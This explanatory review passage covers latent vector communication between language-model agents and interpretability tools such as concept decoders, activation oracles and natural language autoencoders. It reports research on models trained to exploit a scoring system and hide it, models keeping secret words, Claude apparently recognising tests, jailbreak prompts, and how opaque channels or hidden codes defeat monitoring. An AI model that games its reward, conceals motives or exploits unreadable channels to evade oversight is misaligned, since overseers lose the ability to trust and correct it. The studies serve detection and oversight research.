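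Agents on these tests all see the question, so the receiver can solve it alone. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a test that requires information from the sender. The sender reads four made-up pairings of names and code words, and the receiver has to say which name goes with a given word. They tried this with LatentMAS, with KVComm, which passes on selected layers of the cache, and with C2C, which uses a trained adapter to convert one model's cache for another.

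| System | Correct with matched cache (%) | Correct with swapped cache (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100.0 | 11.1 |
| KVComm | 31.6 | 22.6 |
| C2C | 23.0 | 22.7 |

When given the cache from another example, LatentMAS scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because about 64 percent of its answers were the ones that would have been right for that other example. The receiver was evidently using the cache. The audit found no sign that C2C passed on the facts, even though it has an adapter trained for that purpose. According to *Latent Cache Flow*, adapters like C2C's translate token by token and require both models to have the same context, but the models in this test had different contexts. Cheng and colleagues tested only one released version of C2C and don't claim that its reported gains on other tasks are false.

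### What text leaves out

Passing a message through text changes the information in it. *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents* (Wenzel, 2026) compared a text channel with one that sends the features of a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a vector from a few active units. A probe could tell concepts apart with 99.4 percent accuracy from the features and 80.4 percent from the text. After a message had gone through text, 88 percent of the original features had been replaced by different ones.

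Wenzel had expected the richer channel to help with tasks, but despite the probe's 19-point lead, it only matched text on tasks involving concepts in different languages and never did better. Adding the features to a text message didn't help either. Wenzel concludes that the lost features mostly or completely encode surface form, such as phrasing, but suggests that harder tasks might still show an advantage.

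*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* reports a similar gap. Linear probes identified the kind of task and each agent's role almost perfectly. They also detected signs of whether an answer was correct, but these signs were just as strong in a single model working alone, so they came from the underlying model and not from the collaboration. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on the messages of an existing channel and measures whether the receiver can still do its task with the reconstructed messages.

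### Recovering hidden thoughts

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, try to separate the contents of hidden states before agents exchange them. They assume that

H = f(Z),

where Z is a list of underlying variables that they call thoughts, H is the combined hidden states of all the agents and f is an unknown function. Suppose two agents have to recommend a way to get to the airport. One considers luggage and speed and recommends a car. The other considers speed and punctuality and recommends a train. The theorems guarantee that the recovered version of speed, which both agents consider, contains no trace of luggage or punctuality. They also guarantee that the method can work out which agents hold which thoughts.

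This result requires the function f to be smooth and invertible, so that no thought is lost in the hidden states. The fitted model must also reproduce the distribution of hidden states exactly, which in practice would take unlimited data. Of the models that do so, the method must pick one with the fewest links between thoughts and hidden states, and those links must vary enough across the data to be detectable. The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues doesn't cover methods with a built-in bias like this preference for few links, so the two results don't conflict.

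Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee doesn't make the thoughts readable. The theorems separate shared thoughts from private ones, but not shared thoughts from each other. If both agents also considered the cost, the method might return two mixtures of speed and cost, much like u1 and u2. The recovered thoughts also come unnamed and in no particular order. Nothing guarantees that a language model's hidden states arise from a short list of ideas a person would recognise. Hidden states also reflect wording and grammar, which would have to count as thoughts because f has no other inputs.

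### Speed against a readable record

The best-supported advantage of exchanging vectors is that it saves time. *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS*, which is critical of the system in other respects, also found text substantially slower on code. But it found that LatentMAS did as well or better on mathematics and science when nothing was transferred between agents. For such tasks, leaving out the messages would save more time than compressing them. On code, agents that shared vectors did better than a single agent, but agents that exchanged text did much better still. Zou and colleagues found vectors as good as text or better on code, so the evidence on accuracy conflicts.

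The case is stronger when the sender knows something that the receiver needs. With LatentMAS, the receiver answered every question about the made-up pairings correctly, but it also did so when Cheng and colleagues put the pairings directly into its prompt as text. They included the text condition to check that the task was solvable and don't treat it as a comparison of the two channels. Gazzaev and colleagues leave a matched comparison with text to future work.

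Nobody can read the vectors that the agents exchange. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates debugging, monitoring and failure analysis. This drawback is harder to quantify than the time saved. When agents communicate only in text, the transcript contains everything the receiver got from the sender. The text may still mislead, as it did when jointly trained translators used "punk" for a child, but an engineer can see the word and investigate. If agents exchange a cache, the engineer has to run probes and swaps even to learn which topic they discussed.

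Liu recommends text wherever people need to oversee the agents, and vectors for intermediate messages between closely linked agents. *HyLaT* (2026) describes agents that exchange both. When an agent writes its answer, it attends partly to the other agent's text and partly to its own vectors, so the transcript leaves out some of what may have shaped the answer. The paper cautions that attention patterns don't establish causes. Zou and colleagues added a "debug mode" to LatentMAS that converts hidden states into readable text, but an engineer would still have to test whether the next agent used what the text describes.

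## Encoder and decoder pairs trained to explain a model's activations

Agents that exchange vectors leave no record a person can read, but some researchers jointly train two networks so that the messages between them explain a third. This third network, the subject, stays frozen. The encoder compresses the subject's activations (its internal vectors, such as hidden states) into a few concepts or sentences. The decoder uses only these to answer questions or rebuild the activations.

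The essay *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes training an assistant, on large amounts of data, to do a task that requires knowledge of the subject model's internals, such as predicting its behaviour from activations. A narrow interface inside the assistant lets people inspect some of what it has learned. But training shapes this interface too, so its words could take on meanings people don't recognise, or describe things the activations don't contain. A pair's success can also mean rebuilding an activation accurately, answering a question correctly, or helping someone predict what the subject will do, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at another.

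### Sixteen concepts per token

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built the system behind the essay. Its encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, each a learned direction. It turns an activation a into

a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁ · a + b),

where W₁ scores every concept, b is a learned adjustment, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W₂ turns the surviving scores back into a vector. Suppose the activation is (3, 4), b is zero and the dictionary has only three concepts, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, −0.6). The scores are 3, 4 and 0. If TopK keeps only one, and W₂ uses the same directions, the decoder receives (0, 4) and loses the 3.

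The decoder is a copy of the subject model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) with a small set of extra weights to train. Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder together on web text cut into three segments of 16 tokens. The subject processes the first two segments, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third. The loss is the sum of −log(p) over the correct tokens, where p is the probability the decoder gives each one. The gradient of this loss adjusts both networks. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the subject assumes about a user. The encoder never receives the question, so its choice of concepts can't depend on what is asked.

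In one example, the subject's instructions indicated that the user was a woman, and the user asked about brain fog. The encoder compressed only the activations from the user's message. One of the active concepts had a description that mentioned "her", "girl" and "she", which would help the decoder answer a question about gender. In an example with a male user, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A person reading those labels might think the conversation was about Jeff and Luis.

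A separate program writes these descriptions from the passages that activate each concept most. The loss does not reward concepts for being understandable to people. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that training makes the concepts legible to the decoder, which they call a very rough proxy for a human. When they used a frozen sparse autoencoder as the encoder, the decoder answered questions poorly. But when they added known concepts to the subject's activations, the sparse autoencoder's descriptions matched those concepts more often than the jointly trained encoder's did.

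The narrow interface also reduced performance on some tasks. Huang and colleagues used prompts that trick the subject into giving harmful instructions, then asked the decoder what the subject was thinking about. When the request was hidden in a story about a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action 50 percent of the time, while every other method, including asking the subject, did so less than 30 percent of the time. But with another trick, giving the decoder the full activations instead of 16 concepts per token more than tripled its success rate.

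People can use the concepts to check the decoder's surprising answers. When the subject refused harmful requests, Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the subject was more concerned about the user or itself. The decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time, although the subject usually cites the user's safety. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts, but that description also covers full stops, so this is weak support for the decoder's answer. The decoder's answers about the subject's mistaken claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 have better support. The decoder mentioned dates about 30 percent of the time, date concepts were active in over 90 percent of cases, and earlier researchers had corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

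### Asking questions about activations

A simpler design leaves out the encoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes one example, LatentQA, in which researchers give the subject model an instruction such as "talk like a pirate", record its activations, and train a second model to answer questions about them. The correct answers come from the instruction. The subject is frozen, so the two models can't develop a private code, but the second model can still give answers that the activations don't support.

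Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples. Besides questions about instructions, the examples included yes-or-no questions about texts and a task of predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations. To insert an activation v, they add it to the oracle's own vector h at a placeholder token:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

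where ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (0, 20), the result is (3, 9). The rescaling keeps unusually long activations from overwhelming the oracle.

A decoder's correct answer may reveal little about the subject, because a model trained to predict nearby text can reconstruct what the subject was reading and answer from that. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this text inversion and describes it as the usual objection to these methods. In one test with this weakness, Huang and colleagues gave the subject a "top-secret shortcut" to the answer of a mathematics question, and their decoder revealed the shortcut far more often than the subject did when asked. But the shortcut was in the prompt, so the decoder may only have recovered the text.

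Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by using models trained to keep a secret. Some of these models give hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it, and the word doesn't appear in the prompt. The oracle, trained only on activations from the original model, named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. On another test, where the secret was an encoded instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind on three of the four kinds of test.

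The answers are unreliable in other ways. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination, vagueness and the lack of a way to verify faithfulness as problems, and suggests using better training conversations and activations from several layers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that rewording a question could shift its own oracles' scores by 10 percent.

### From an activation to English and back

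Anthropic's main method needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, jointly train two modified copies of the subject. The verbalizer takes one activation h in place of a word's embedding and writes a description z of four or five short passages. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads only the description and produces a vector R(z). The loss is

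‖h − R(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The description consists of discrete words, so the verbalizer learns by reward, as senders in signalling games often do. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average reconstruction loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the score is 0.7. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

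One activation came from Claude Opus 4.6 as it wrote a rhyming couplet, at the line break after the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit several times, although the word hadn't yet appeared, and the model usually ended its second line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation at the line break. The model then ended its second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

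This intervention shows that the reconstructor's vectors affect the subject in the expected direction, but it's weaker evidence that the description was complete. When the researchers replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction instead of adding the difference, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, but at a layer that earlier research had linked to planning rhymes.

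### Keeping the descriptions in English

The reconstruction loss doesn't require the text to be English. In early runs, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while the reconstruction score rose, much as the jointly trained translators drifted while their German improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start both networks with ordinary supervised training. Another Claude model reads passages and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each, and the two networks learn to convert between these summaries and the matching activations. Reward training then penalizes moving away from the resulting style.

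This keeps the text fluent, but the style comes from another model's guesses about the text, and that model had no access to the activations. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

To look for hidden codes, the researchers altered the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, and the gap didn't grow during training. A code that depended on exact wording, as CycleGAN's code depended on exact pixels, would probably not have survived translation. But a code based on false statements could survive it. For example, if the verbalizer always mentioned a particular king when the text was about Korean archives, the French version would mention him too, and the reconstructor could still use his name as a sign for archives.

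### Statements that help and are false

The descriptions contain many false statements. One description mentioned a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's theme were more often true than statements about details, and that true statements were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

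They also deleted statements one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true statements did more harm on average than deleting false ones. But deleting false statements related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, which suggests that the reconstructor gets useful information from some false statements. The results were too noisy for the reconstructor to reliably check any single statement.

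Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this problem follows from the training objective, which requires a description to contain enough information to identify an activation but doesn't require the description to be true of it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites early evidence from a similar system by Chalnev. That system's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

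Further training can make descriptions less useful even as reconstruction improves. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained 12 pairs on the language model Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. All the scores rose during the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstruction score kept rising, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and which technique the model was using on a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information more useful for reconstruction had replaced these details in the descriptions.

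Adding a reward from an AI judge that checks statements against the text reduced false statements. The descriptions became vague and full of hedges when this reward was used throughout training. Using it only for the last 50 steps made them substantially more accurate, with little loss in other respects. The judge can check only what the text contains, so it would not penalize a false statement about the subject's reasoning.

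### What a correct description proves

Safety researchers care most about statements that describe reasoning. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude recognised a test on 26 percent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and the rate fell or stayed the same. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but point out that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to these changes in the same way as a belief about being tested.

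Šekrst and Geld make a similar objection to another experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number, but its instructions mentioned a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of one activation to say that even numbers brought a penalty, then added the resulting difference to the model's activations, as they had in the rabbit experiment. Odd answers became more common. They see this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may work like a new instruction. The result is also fragile, since the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

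Descriptions of activations can help investigators even when it is unclear where the information in them came from. Anthropic trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known errors in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it does so. Without access to the training data, an AI investigator found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts using natural language autoencoders, compared with under 3 percent using other tools. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so the information may have come from the verbalizer's own weights rather than the activation. Training the verbalizer on the original model rules this out. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions of the difference between an original model and a copy that keeps a word secret revealed the word for most copies.

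Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions can also contain information that the subject fails to report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. It was nearly always more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B when given only the text, so the descriptions could add less.

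### Predicting what the model will do

An explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this on behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

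They collected many such experiments, gave an AI predictor the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions, the predictor could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of these tools improved the predictions for either of the two main subjects or with any of the three families of predictor.

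The predictor used the tools, and they sometimes helped, but misleading or missing information cancelled out the gains. The tools' outputs usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated a cause in only 0.6 percent of cases. Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they used descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their improved design helped beyond the first 100 steps. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

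These results are consistent with the success with secret words, because the conversation often shows the cause of an ordinary mistake but doesn't contain the secret word. In addition, the predictors were capable AI models, and a person might get more from the tools. The researchers excluded interventions on the subject, since changing the prompt and watching the result would give the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues had more success training the subject models themselves on the outcomes of these experiments. The models became substantially better at predicting whether an edit would change their own behaviour, including on kinds of prompt they hadn't trained on. Training them to explain the behaviour in their own words gave weaker and more mixed results.
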